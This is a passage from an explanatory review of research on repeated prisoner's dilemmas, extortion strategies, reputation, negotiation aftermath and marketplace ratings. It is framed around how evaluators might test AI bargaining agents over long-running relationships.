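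Short tests are misleading because most end before either player errs. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the chance that neither errs is .99²⁰, or about 82%, in a ten-round match and .99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, in a hundred-round match. Two tit-for-tat players therefore average about 2.94 points a round over ten rounds and 2.62 over a hundred. An evaluator who ran only ten-round matches would see almost perfect cooperation and seldom see how an agent handles a mistake.

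An evaluator who waits for a mistake needs about 150 rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The evaluator could instead cause a mistake by having the partner defect once in round three, then watch the next dozen rounds. To see how the agent behaves after its own mistake, the evaluator could replace one of the agent's cooperative moves with a defection.

One remedy for the cycle is generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also lets a defection pass with some fixed probability g. The ceiling on g comes from two ways of exploiting it, if we assume a long future. A partner that defects once and then makes peace gains 2 points, and in the next round loses 3 points with probability 1 − g. This is unprofitable if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner that always defects gets 5 points when it is forgiven and 1 when it isn't, an average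 of 1 + 4g, which stays at or below 3 if g is at most 1/2. The stricter limit is 1/3. (The Stanford entry gives 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints, due to Molander, also yields one third.)

Forgiving a third of defections stops most cycles of retaliation quickly. After a mistake, two generous players retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. At the same 1% error rate, they average 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat. The two strategies score almost the same over ten rounds, so ranking them requires either a much longer match or a mistake introduced on purpose.

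Generosity has to be smaller when the relationship is likely to be short. With continuation probability δ, the first condition becomes 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). This maximum is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat is only just strict enough to deter defection.

Another remedy leaves the repair to the player who made the mistake. A contrite player that has defected by accident accepts the punishment and doesn't answer it. A third approach, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 points and switches after getting 1 or 0. Suppose A defects by mistake in round one, and both players use the same strategy (A's move first, C for cooperate and D for defect):

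| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

The first two columns are identical until round three. In round two, win-stay, lose-shift looks like the most hostile of the three because both players are defecting, but this mutual defection is what makes both return to cooperation in the next round. The strategy does badly against a partner who always defects. It cooperates every other round and averages half a point, while the partner averages 3.

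Which remedy works best depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrite tit-for-tat does even better when they have. Contrition also requires an agent to know that it made the mistake. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection and retaliates, A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Each thinks the other started it, so two contrite players can fall into the same cycle as two strict ones. A buyer's agent that misreads a delivery record could set off this cycle in the same way.

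### Extortion

Defection is a crude way to exploit a partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a subtler one. They considered strategies that consist of four probabilities, one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, and showed that a player can choose the four so as to force a fixed linear relation between its own long-run score and its partner's. They call these zero-determinant strategies, after the step in the algebra where a determinant vanishes. An extortion strategy is one that enforces

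(own score − 1) = χ · (partner's score − 1)

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Each score is an average per round, and 1 is what both get from mutual defection. For a factor of 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner alone defected, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection.

The partner can raise its score only by cooperating more, and every point it gains gives the extortioner three. If the partner cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages about 3.73 points per round and the partner about 1.91. These are the highest scores either can get while the extortioner uses this strategy, and the extortioner's is higher than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help the partner,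 because the scores are the same as if it had remembered only one round.

Extortion is easy to miss in a short test. If this extortioner opens by cooperating and its partner always cooperates, there is a 51% chance that it won't defect in the first five rounds, so in about half of five-round tests it would look as cooperative as any other agent.

No partner can outscore an extortioner in the long run. Whether it does well against a whole population is another matter, because the population may contain other extortioners. Two extortioners can each satisfy their own equation only if both score 1. To see what follows, compare this extortioner with a generous strategy that falls short of 3 points by one and a half times as much as its partner does. Their long-run averages, calculated from the two equations, are:

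| Average for | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| **Generous player** | 1.29 | 3.00 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner wins 1.86 to 1.29. But against the same partner, whether generous or extortionate, a generous player scores more than an extortioner would. In a population with just one of each, the extortioner comes out ahead because it never faces a copy of itself. In a group of five, one generous player among four extortioners averages 1.29, while the extortioners average 1.21.

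Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind and simulated it. In their simulations, 100 players copied one another's strategies, with higher scorers more likely to be copied. Populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity, although generous players by definition lose to defectors head to head. When players could adopt any strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the successful generous strategies as they would have by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations. In a large population, generosity survives only if the generous player falls short of the mutual-cooperation score by at most about twice as much as its partner does.

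The ranking therefore depends on whom the agents meet and on whether success leads others to copy them. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports an exception. If the players come from two separate populations, extortion can get the upper hand in the one that evolves more slowly. A firm that updates its purchasing agent once a year would be on the slower side if its suppliers adjust their conduct every week.

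Press and Dyson expected extortion to work best on a partner who simply adjusts its play to raise its own score. A partner who thinks the extortioner might change can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, though this lowers both players' scores. Experiments with people show both reactions. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people held back their cooperation even though this lowered their own scores.

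*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite. In that experiment, people played long games against what they knew was a computer, and the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. People presumably see little point in punishing a program that can't be shamed or persuaded. This matters for AI agents because their partners will often know they are dealing with a program. A longer follow-up favours the exploiter in this case, so an evaluator can't assume that a longer test will always expose exploitation.

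### Reputation among strangers

In the cases so far, the wronged partner does the punishing. An agent that exploits a different stranger every time would escape punishment unless strangers hear what it has done. Game theorists call cooperation that relies on such news indirect reciprocity. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity builds on individuals' own memories, while indirect reciprocity builds on a group's collective memory, so it can work even if no two agents meet twice.

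The standard model comes from Nowak and Sigmund (1998). In each encounter, a donor can give up some payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. Every player has an image score, which in its simplest form counts how often that player has helped others. Donors help recipients whose score is high enough. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, explains that cooperators can then avoid exploitation by spotting free-riders in advance. It also reports Wedekind and Milinski's finding that people consider image scores when deciding whom to help. It adds that whether a good reputation is worth building depends on population size, how reliably scores are passed on, and how many encounters remain.

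The ranking reverses sooner when news of defection spreads faster. Suppose a defector meets a new partner in every deal, and each past victim has a one-in-ten chance of having warned that partner. A warned partner defects, leaving the defector with 1 point, and an unwarned one cooperates. The defector's expected score is 5 points in the first deal, 4.6 in the second and 4.24 in the third, while a cooperator earns 3 every time. The cooperator's total score overtakes the defector's in the seventeenth deal, or never if nobody passes on warnings. Against a single tit-for-tat partner, it does so in the third round.

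Image scoring counts any refusal to help as bad, whoever the recipient was, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to measure an agent. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat loses reputation. The next donor may then refuse to help that agent and lose reputation too, so refusals can spread among agents that have cheated nobody. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later work found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to help by mistake. Sugden's alternative, called standing, takes the recipient into account. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing.

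Standing is fairer but needs more information, because an observer has to know what the recipient did before. An evaluator who records only how often an AI agent refused a deal is using the cruder rule, and would rank an agent that avoids cheats below one that deals with anybody.

### Known endings, exits and unresponsive partners

The thresholds above assume that another round is always possible. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat nine times and then defects gets 32 points, compared with 30 for an agent that always cooperates. Two players who both see this will both defect in round ten, whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

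The Stanford entry reports that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Cooperating until near the end can be rational for a player who thinks its partner might be playing tit-for-tat. Still, an agent told the number of rounds may defect at the end for a reason that wouldn't apply in an open-ended relationship. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each round the same probability of being the last and telling the agent only that probability. If the agent will work under contracts with a known end date, though, the final rounds are the part worth testing.

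The standard model also assumes that a mistreated player can defect in return but can't leave, and that the chance of another round doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. But a supplier deciding whether to renew a contract bases the decision mostly on how the other side has behaved. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, players can also opt out for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Suppose this payoff is 2, and a partner leaves for good after one defection. The defector now gets 5 points and then 2 a round, so the cooperator catches up in the third round and leads from the fourth. Cooperation has the higher expected total only if the continuation probability is above 2/3, rather than 1/2 as before. Leaving protects the partner better than retaliating does and ends any cycle of retaliation, but it punishes the defector less. If the defector can replace each lost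 partner with an unsuspecting new one, it gets 5 points every round and stays ahead of the cooperator.

Playing more rounds doesn't change which agent scores higher if the partner ignores the agent's moves. Against a partner that always cooperates, a defector leads a cooperator 50 to 30 after ten rounds and 500 to 300 after a hundred. Against a partner that always defects, the defector earns 1 point a round and the cooperator earns none. With scripted partners like these, a longer test adds precision but measures nothing that a single round would miss.

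Even among partners that respond, the best strategy depends on which ones are present. Tit-for-tat finished only fourteenth of fifty in a tournament that closely copied Axelrod's about twenty years later. One of the two top-scoring strategies used the first six rounds to identify its opponent, then played whatever did best against it. Its designer had correctly guessed which kinds of programs others would submit. More recently, researchers trained strategies on a public library of more than 200 programs and compared how they did in many different groups drawn from it. The strategies that did well tended to cooperate about as often as the average player around them. An agent's rate of cooperation in a test would then depend partly on its test partners. The library is an odd sample, though, since its contributors were presumably trying to beat the programs already in it.

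## People who negotiate and then deal with each other again

Unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, which responded only to one another's moves, people also respond to how a deal came about. A supplier can get a fair price and still resent the threats made during the negotiation, and that resentment may affect the next delivery more than the price does. Psychologists have tried to measure what negotiators come away with besides the terms, and to find out whether it predicts anything.

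In most negotiation experiments, two strangers bargain once and part, with or without a deal. These experiments end too early to show how bargaining affects later dealings. Hart and Schweitzer, in *Getting to less* (2020), surveyed the negotiation studies that five journals had published over about five years. Nearly half involved services, where most of the value comes after the deal is signed, but none of those examined how the bargaining affected the later work. Hart and Schweitzer also reviewed older research and found that assertive tactics, such as extreme first offers and displays of anger, generally win better terms in single deals, as do some cooperative tactics, such as asking questions and making concessions.

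### Subjective value

Subjective value is how a negotiator feels after a negotiation about the outcome, the process, themselves and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?* (2006), arrived at these four parts by asking 103 people (students, Boston-area residents and professional negotiators) to list what had mattered to them in two recent negotiations, one personal and one in business. Half listed nothing about the terms of the deal. The rest rated the terms no more important than the other things they had listed.

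The researchers sorted the answers into 20 categories and wrote two examples of each on cards. Fifteen members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, a research consortium, then grouped the cards by similarity. A cluster analysis of their groupings gave four parts:

| Feelings about | Examples |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Satisfaction with the terms, a fair division |
| The self | Saving face, living up to one's own standards |
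| The process | Being listened to, fair treatment |
| The relationship | Trust, a good foundation for the future |

The Subjective Value Inventory is a set of 16 questions that negotiators answer after they finish bargaining. To develop it, researchers drafted 66 questions, tried them on 141 business students, and kept the best four for each of its four parts. In a second sample of 272 students, the four parts fitted the answers better than a single overall score did. Feelings about the process and the relationship were correlated closely enough to count as two sides of rapport.

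The researchers then tested the inventory on 104 master's students, who bargained in pairs over the sale of recycling equipment and earned points for the terms they reached. A student's points correlated only .25 with feelings about the outcome, and had no significant correlation with the inventory's other three parts. Weeks later, the students rated their earlier partners as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Those who had reported higher subjective value after bargaining with someone were keener to team up with that person. The points they had scored made no difference, which is somewhat surprising because a partner who had beaten them soundly might have made a useful teammate against another pair.

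Students' own feelings predicted their choice. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier will renew should therefore ask how satisfied the supplier is. The buyer's own satisfaction is a poor substitute and might even predict the opposite, since students were slightly less keen on partners who had come away pleased, although this trend was only marginally significant. Curhan and colleagues speculate that the pleased partners may have seemed to gloat.

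### A year later, and in a second round

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) applied the same idea to real job offers in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*. They asked employees how they had felt about negotiating the offer and surveyed them again a year later. Those who had reported higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms of the offers had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes. This may be because people soon get used to a salary, or because the offers were too similar for salary to predict much.

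Also, people who intend to leave a job don't always do so. Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot* describes a similar finding, that MBAs who felt their job negotiations had been unjust were more inclined to leave their companies, and notes that this inclination predicts actual exits. But each imperfect correlation in the chain weakens the prediction. If subjective value correlated −.30 with the intention to leave, the intention correlated .40 with leaving, and nothing else connected subjective value to leaving, then subjective value would correlate only −.12 with leaving. An evaluator who wants to predict whether a relationship will continue should therefore record actual departures.

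In *The objective value of subjective value* (2010), Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft had people negotiate in two rounds. Those with higher subjective value in the first round got better results in the second, individually and jointly with their counterparts, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. Subjective value, but not first-round economic performance, also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again. This study comes closer to what an evaluator needs because its later outcome includes economic results as well as opinions. Someone who gives high ratings on every questionnaire would look satisfied both at signing and a year later, but that habit wouldn't earn them more in a second negotiation.

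### Could personality explain it?

In the recycling exercise, Curhan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any part of subjective value and Machiavellianism or the "big five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). They were testing whether subjective value is an indirect measure of temperament. It could be if some people are easy to please, or agreeable enough that both their negotiations and their jobs go well.

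With 104 students, though, a correlation has to reach about .19 to be significant, and the researchers measured each Big Five trait with only three questions, so they could have missed weak correlations. Weak correlations wouldn't explain much. A trait that correlated .20 with subjective value and .30 with job satisfaction a year later would by itself create a correlation of only .06 between the two. Personality may have more influence outside the classroom, where people choose their partners instead of being assigned one at random.

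The employer seems a likelier explanation for the job-offer results. A considerate employer probably negotiates considerately and keeps treating its staff well, so feelings at signing would predict satisfaction a year later even if the negotiation itself changed nothing. The research that Vanderbilt University describes controlled for the graduates' satisfaction with the deal and their impressions of the company's personnel practices, and feelings about the negotiation still predicted wanting to leave. But neither control perfectly measures how good the employer is. In the two-round study, skill could also contribute to the results, since a skilled negotiator may enjoy the first round and do well in the second. Controlling for one round's economic results can't fully remove the effect of skill because those results are too noisy.

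An evaluator can use subjective value to forecast which relationships will last, even if it only reflects a good employer or a good match. But deciding whether to train an agent to bargain more gently requires an experiment, because the evaluator needs to know whether the bargaining itself causes the later behaviour.

### Work after the agreement

Hart and Schweitzer ran six such experiments. In each, they randomly assigned people to negotiate a wage with an employer or to accept a wage the employer announced. The employer was really a research assistant following a script, and in most cases the wage came to 250 points either way. The worker then did a tedious task that earned money for the employer. Workers kept their full wage however little they did, so any effort was a favour. In the table, the last column divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of individual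 scores:

| Study | People | Task | Negotiated wage | Fixed wage | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Letter strings counted correctly | 24.7 | 34.2 | .39 |
| 2 | 162 | Words written in short essays | 96.4 | 132.6 | .43 |
| 3 | 259 | Sliders placed correctly | 37.9 | 44.0 | .18 |
| 4 | 190 | Letter strings, half after meeting in person | 21.5 | 26.4 | .29 |
| 5 | 188 | Letter strings, after a three-issue contract | 23.9 | 29.6 | .36 |
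| 6 | 232 | Items moved on a screen | 31.0 | 40.7 | .23 |

Workers who had negotiated did 14% to 28% less work. In studies 3 and 6 the difference was significant only after adjustment for other variables, which in study 3 included the workers' mood, reported after they finished the work. But the average effect is about .3 of a standard deviation, and a study of 200 people would detect it only a little more than half the time, so two nonsignificant results in six studies are about what one would expect if the effect is real.

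In the first study, the wage alone is a misleading measure of how well the employer did. Some workers settled for less than 250 points, so negotiating lowered the average wage to about 242 and saved the employer about 8 points. But workers who had negotiated completed 9.5 fewer correct strings in seven minutes, and each string was worth 5 points to the employer. Overall, negotiating would leave the employer about 39 points worse off. To break even, the employer would have had to cut the wage by nearly a fifth.

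The workers may have been reacting more to meanness than to bargaining. In most of the studies, the negotiating employer opened with 150 points out of a budget of 500, and in two of them the script allowed it to end with "250 or you get nothing". The employer with a fixed wage offered 250. In a supplementary study, friendly tactics reduced the harm. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, cited the research as evidence that a softer approach can often produce better long-term outcomes. That may well be true, but the six studies compared negotiating with not negotiating, and the later work began within minutes and lasted only a few minutes.

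The time and effort of negotiating do not seem to explain the effect. In study 6, the workers with a fixed wage wrote extra essays beforehand, so they had spent longer in the experiment before starting work, yet they still did more work than those who had negotiated. Hart and Schweitzer attribute the effect to perceived conflict. In all six studies, people who had negotiated were more likely to see the employer as a competitor with opposing interests, and the effect of negotiating was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for this perception. However, they asked about conflict only after the work, so someone who had done very little might have justified it by deciding that the employer was an opponent.

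Study 5 suggests that subjective value can't stand in for every later outcome. Workers who had negotiated felt better about the process than those who had not (3.31 against 2.87 on a seven-point scale), yet they did less work. Neither feelings about the process nor feelings about the outcome predicted how much work people did. Both scales were short and rather unreliable, and the study left out the inventory's separate scales for the self and the relationship. The conflict questionnaire, which did predict work, included a question about whether people would want to work with the employer again. So the relationship questions may be the useful ones for predicting performance, and a good process score may be a poor guide to it.

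In the same study, workers who trusted the employer more did more work, but those who had negotiated trusted it only slightly less, and that difference was not significant. Hart, Campagna and colleagues returned to the effect of negotiating on trust and performance in a conference paper, *Getting off on the wrong foot*. In *After the deal*, Mislin, Campagna and Bottom had people negotiate an employment contract in the laboratory. Trust built through informal talk led people to carry out the agreement more vigorously, and so did adequate contingent terms, which depend on what happens later. A buyer that has bargained hard might therefore protect itself partly through the contract, at least for work that a contract can specify.

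### Anger and settling scores

Anger often gets a negotiator better terms, and some negotiators fake it. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna and colleagues, 2016) examined the effects of faked anger. According to Hart and Schweitzer's summary, people trusted an angry counterpart less than a neutral one, were more likely to abandon an agreed deal for a competing offer, and contributed less in a later game. An evaluator who recorded the terms when the deal was agreed would credit the angry negotiator with a deal that might never take effect. Exploding offers, which expire unless accepted quickly, also reduced contributions in a later game.

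Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, propose that people keep something like an account for each person they deal with. A gain leaves a debt of gratitude, and a loss leaves a score to settle. In their first experiment, they told 82 students that another student had divided $5 between the two of them. Some students received $2.60 and the others 10 cents. The students then reported their feelings towards this person and made 12 choices about dividing points with them, one of which would count for real money. One choice offered these options:

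| Option | Points for self | Points for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 480 | 80 |
| Individualist | 540 | 280 |
| Cooperative | 480 | 480 |

Compared with picking the individualist option, someone who picks the competitive option gives up 60 points to lower the other person's score by 200, while someone who picks the cooperative option gives up 60 points to raise it by 200.

Finally, the students wrote an opening demand for a job negotiation, either with the person who had divided the money or with somebody else. The experiment ended there because the other student was fictitious. Mislin and colleagues found that the earlier gain or loss changed people's feelings, point choices and opening demands. In a second experiment, it also changed how people bargained and carried out the resulting agreement.

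*Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) found that students had more trouble getting over a betrayal at the start of a relationship than one that came after the relationship was established. The students played a game with a partner that, unknown to them, was a computer, as Live Science's *Study Reveals Why First Impressions Count* explains. An evaluator who always has the test partner suffer its one defection in the first round may therefore overestimate how long the damage from a later defection would last.

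In *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs on subsequent behaviors and perceptions*, Campagna, Mislin and colleagues report a longitudinal field study and two experiments. People tended to forgive a violation that came soon after a good first meeting, because they relied on their first impression. But they later placed the most trust in people they had distrusted at first who then passed up a chance to exploit them. An agent's reputation with a partner after one meeting can thus be a poor guide to its reputation after several.

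### Cases without a visible cost

Hard bargaining doesn't always do damage. *The value of employment counter offers*, in Ivey Business Journal, describes a survey from late 2018 in which job candidates who asked for a moderate increase ended up with higher final offers than those who asked for a small one. Employers did not think them less valuable, loyal or likeable. The survey measured impressions, though, not what happened after the candidates started work. Unemployment was also below 4%, and employers with more applicants to choose from might have been less tolerant.

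Hart, Bear and Ren (2024), in *Research: Negotiating Is Unlikely to Jeopardize Your Job Offer*, found across seven studies that candidates overestimate the risk that negotiating will lose them the deal, putting it much higher than managers do. This is compatible with the lost work in Hart and Schweitzer's experiments, where nearly everyone reached an agreement and the drop in effort came afterward. A manager can likewise keep an offer open while being unhappy about the negotiation. Also, a candidate who negotiates a higher wage will do the work personally, whereas an employer who negotiates a lower one depends on somebody else's effort.

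An angry negotiator may even benefit again in a later negotiation. Hart and Schweitzer also cite work by Van Kleef and De Dreu in which people who had negotiated with an angry counterpart made less profit in a subsequent negotiation. If people earn less when they meet the same counterpart again, that counterpart may be gaining what they lose. An experiment that measured only money over two rounds could then rank the angry negotiator first both times, even if its partner had decided never to deal with it again.

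### Which findings might hold for software?

The drop in work in Hart and Schweitzer's experiments depends on effort being unpleasant and voluntary. A program that fills a seller's orders avoids no unpleasant effort by filling them badly, so the effect may not occur when two programs bargain. It could still occur if the seller's staff read the messages, or if the program can choose how much costly computing to use on a customer. Contracts leave many such choices open, including which of two orders to ship first.

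Settling scores doesn't require feelings. Tit-for-tat retaliates without any, and so would a purchasing program that had a record of past deals and a rule for using it. The point choices that Mislin and colleagues gave their students would work as a test, because they don't ask the agent how it feels. An agent that only maximises its own points would take 540 and leave the other 280, whatever the other had done before. If it gave up points to harm a partner that had cheated it, the evaluator would have direct evidence of a grudge, or of something that works like one. (Whether an AI agent's answers to the Subjective Value Inventory mean anything is a separate problem.)

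People who faced an angry counterpart became more likely to leave a deal for a better one. Software may behave differently, because a program that always takes the best available offer would leave a polite partner as readily as a rude one.

Much depends on whether the counterpart is a person. In *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, Elfenbein and Curhan argue that negotiators need to pay more attention to their counterpart's feelings when they communicate by text alone, because text lacks tone of voice and facial expression. This would apply to most AI agents that bargain with people. In study 4 of Hart and Schweitzer's series, people perceived more conflict after bargaining by computer chat than after meeting face to face, but the amount of work they did was not significantly different.

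People may also be less inclined to punish a program than a person, as the two experiments on extortion suggested. A human supplier might overlook a threat from a purchasing program that they would not forgive from a human buyer. Or they might blame the firm that deployed the program and stop dealing with that firm.

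## Market records of reputation and repeat business

Most experiments on negotiators end within minutes or weeks, while marketplaces keep years of records on people trading with their own money. Researchers can use these records to measure reputation and continued dealing, but the records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the traders to behave well or badly, and many never reported how they were treated.

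### What a good reputation earns

On the auction site eBay, the buyer and seller in a completed sale can each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. In the early 2000s, a seller's score was the number of users who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively, and eBay displayed it beside every item. Sellers with high scores often get higher prices. This is weak evidence that reputation raises prices, because experienced sellers also tend to write better descriptions, answer questions faster and offer better goods.

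Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, their co-author John Swanson, sold old postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He also opened seven new accounts with no ratings. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name. He put the lots in each pair on sale two weeks apart so that buyers wouldn't notice the match.

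The researchers excluded two of the 200 pairs because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. The established account did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1% more than the new ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of the premium is quite uncertain.

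The 8.1% premium may reflect repeat business as well as reputation among strangers. Buyers who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots (counting each bidder once per lot), but only 11% of those on the new accounts' lots.

The new accounts gave the same good service for twelve weeks and earned up to 17 positive ratings each and no negative ones. The researchers found no evidence that these ratings raised what buyers would pay. An evaluator who followed a new agent for twelve weeks could miss the return on good conduct.

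A premium of 8.1% on a $15 lot is about $1.20. A seller who took the money for the lot and kept the cards would gain up to $15. Even if the seller then lost the whole premium on every later sale, the losses would not exceed the gain until the 13th sale.

### After the first negative rating

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave them one or two negative ratings. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts without negatives sold 16 of their 35 lots and those with negatives sold 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspected that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one negative barely changes, and never opened the comments.

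The sales histories of real sellers suggest a much larger effect. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that a seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Over eight weeks, a seller starting at 100 sales a week would grow to about 148 at the first rate or shrink to about 51 at the second.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The planted ratings changed only the seller's rating, while a real negative rating often follows a real failure. A shortage of time, for example, may lead a seller both to ship late, which earns a negative rating, and to list fewer items. The effect of ratings also depends on how they are displayed. In 2003, eBay began showing the percentage of positive ratings next to the score, and Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier draft by Cabral and Hortacsu in which negative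 ratings affected prices only after that change.

Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. They may have left because of the bad ratings, or they may have already decided to leave and stopped making an effort, like a player who defects in the last round because no punishment can follow. Dated records of shipping times and new listings would help distinguish these explanations, since a seller who is planning to leave should start providing worse service before sales fall.

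Early ratings carry some information about later conduct. Resnick and colleagues looked at sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 21 of 2,948 sales (0.7%), while sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating received one on 7 of 280 (2.5%). The risk was 3.5 times as high in the second group, but the correlation between earlier and later bad ratings was only about .05 because bad ratings were rare in both groups. The change in risk is therefore useful alongside the correlation when screening agents for rare but serious misconduct.

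### Ratings that nobody leaves

Earlier research by Resnick and Zeckhauser found that only about 1% of eBay sellers' transactions received a negative rating from the buyer, and that only half of buyers left any rating. Unhappy buyers had reasons to keep quiet, so the low rate may not mean that nearly everyone was satisfied. Chicago Booth, the business school, notes that leaving a negative rating takes more effort than staying silent and that at least one seller has sued a buyer over one.

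Sellers could retaliate against a negative rating by rating the buyer negatively. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, argue that reciprocity distorts which ratings people leave and what those ratings contain. In their laboratory experiments, changing how feedback passed between traders made ratings more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient. One way to prevent retaliation is to hide both ratings until each side has submitted one.

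The economist Saeedi studied a change in eBay's rules that addressed retaliation by sellers and observed that the marketplace's overall quality improved. But rules meant to repair bad ratings can create new problems. Bolton and colleagues later studied how traders game the option to withdraw feedback. For instance, a seller could answer a fair negative rating with an unfair one, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdraws the fair one.

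Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, treated silence as information. The percentage that eBay displayed was the share of positive ratings among all ratings. Their measure, the "effective percent positive", is the share of all sales that led to a positive rating, so a silent buyer lowers it just as an openly unhappy one does. Take two invented sellers with 100 sales each. Half of their satisfied buyers leave ratings, but seller A is known to retaliate:

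| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy buyers | 20 | 10 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 5 |
| Positive ratings | 40 | 45 |
| Positive share of ratings | 98% | 90% |
| Positive share of sales | 40% | 45% |

Seller A has twice as many unhappy buyers and a much better displayed percentage. Counting silence puts seller B ahead.

Nosko and Tadelis checked this measure against whether buyers came back to eBay. Whether buyers came back to the same seller would be less informative, because someone who buys a guitar has little reason to do so soon, however good the service. Buyers also judge the whole site by a single purchase. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) explains that a poor seller damages both its own reputation and the buyer's opinion of the platform. In a controlled experiment, Nosko and Tadelis gave priority to sellers who did well on their measure, and they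 report that this benefited the platform.

When a seller drives a buyer away from eBay, much of the harm falls on other sellers. Suppose the buyer would have spent $500 a year on the site, $5 of it with that seller. The seller loses $5 a year in sales, and the others lose $495. Similarly, an AI agent's profits could stay high for years while its conduct drove others out of the market. Tracking those profits for longer would not reveal the damage, because the losses would appear in other agents' accounts.

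Counting silence can mislead because it assumes that different sellers have customers with similar habits. If half of one agent's customers are programs that never leave ratings, the agent will look bad however well it behaves. It would be fairer to compare each customer's silence with how often that customer rates other sellers. Even then, a useful record may take a long time to build. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) say in *Learning from Online Ratings* that it remains unclear how many transactions it takes for ratings to reveal what kind of seller someone is.

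### Roses and the auction price

Measuring continuation requires a different kind of record, one that includes what each side could have got elsewhere. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, found one in Kenya's rose trade. Kenyan growers can sell roses at auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign wholesalers. The auction house checks the quality and makes sure the buyer pays. In direct sales, the grower and wholesaler usually agree on a price for the whole season.

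Courts do little to enforce the direct agreements. Roses spoil quickly, so if a buyer claims that they arrived in poor condition, nobody can prove otherwise. Of 74 growers surveyed, 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volume, quality or delivery dates. Both sides stay honest mostly because of the prospect of future trade.

Auction prices can be used to estimate how much the prospect of future business is worth. Suppose a grower has promised a wholesaler 50,000 stems at 20 cents each, and the auction price that week, after fees, rises to 30 cents. The grower could earn an extra $5,000 by breaking the promise and selling at auction. If the grower delivers anyway, and cares only about money, keeping the wholesaler's business must be worth at least $5,000. This minimum holds even if the wholesaler might have forgiven a missed delivery,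 because the grower then gave up $5,000 to avoid only a chance of losing the relationship.

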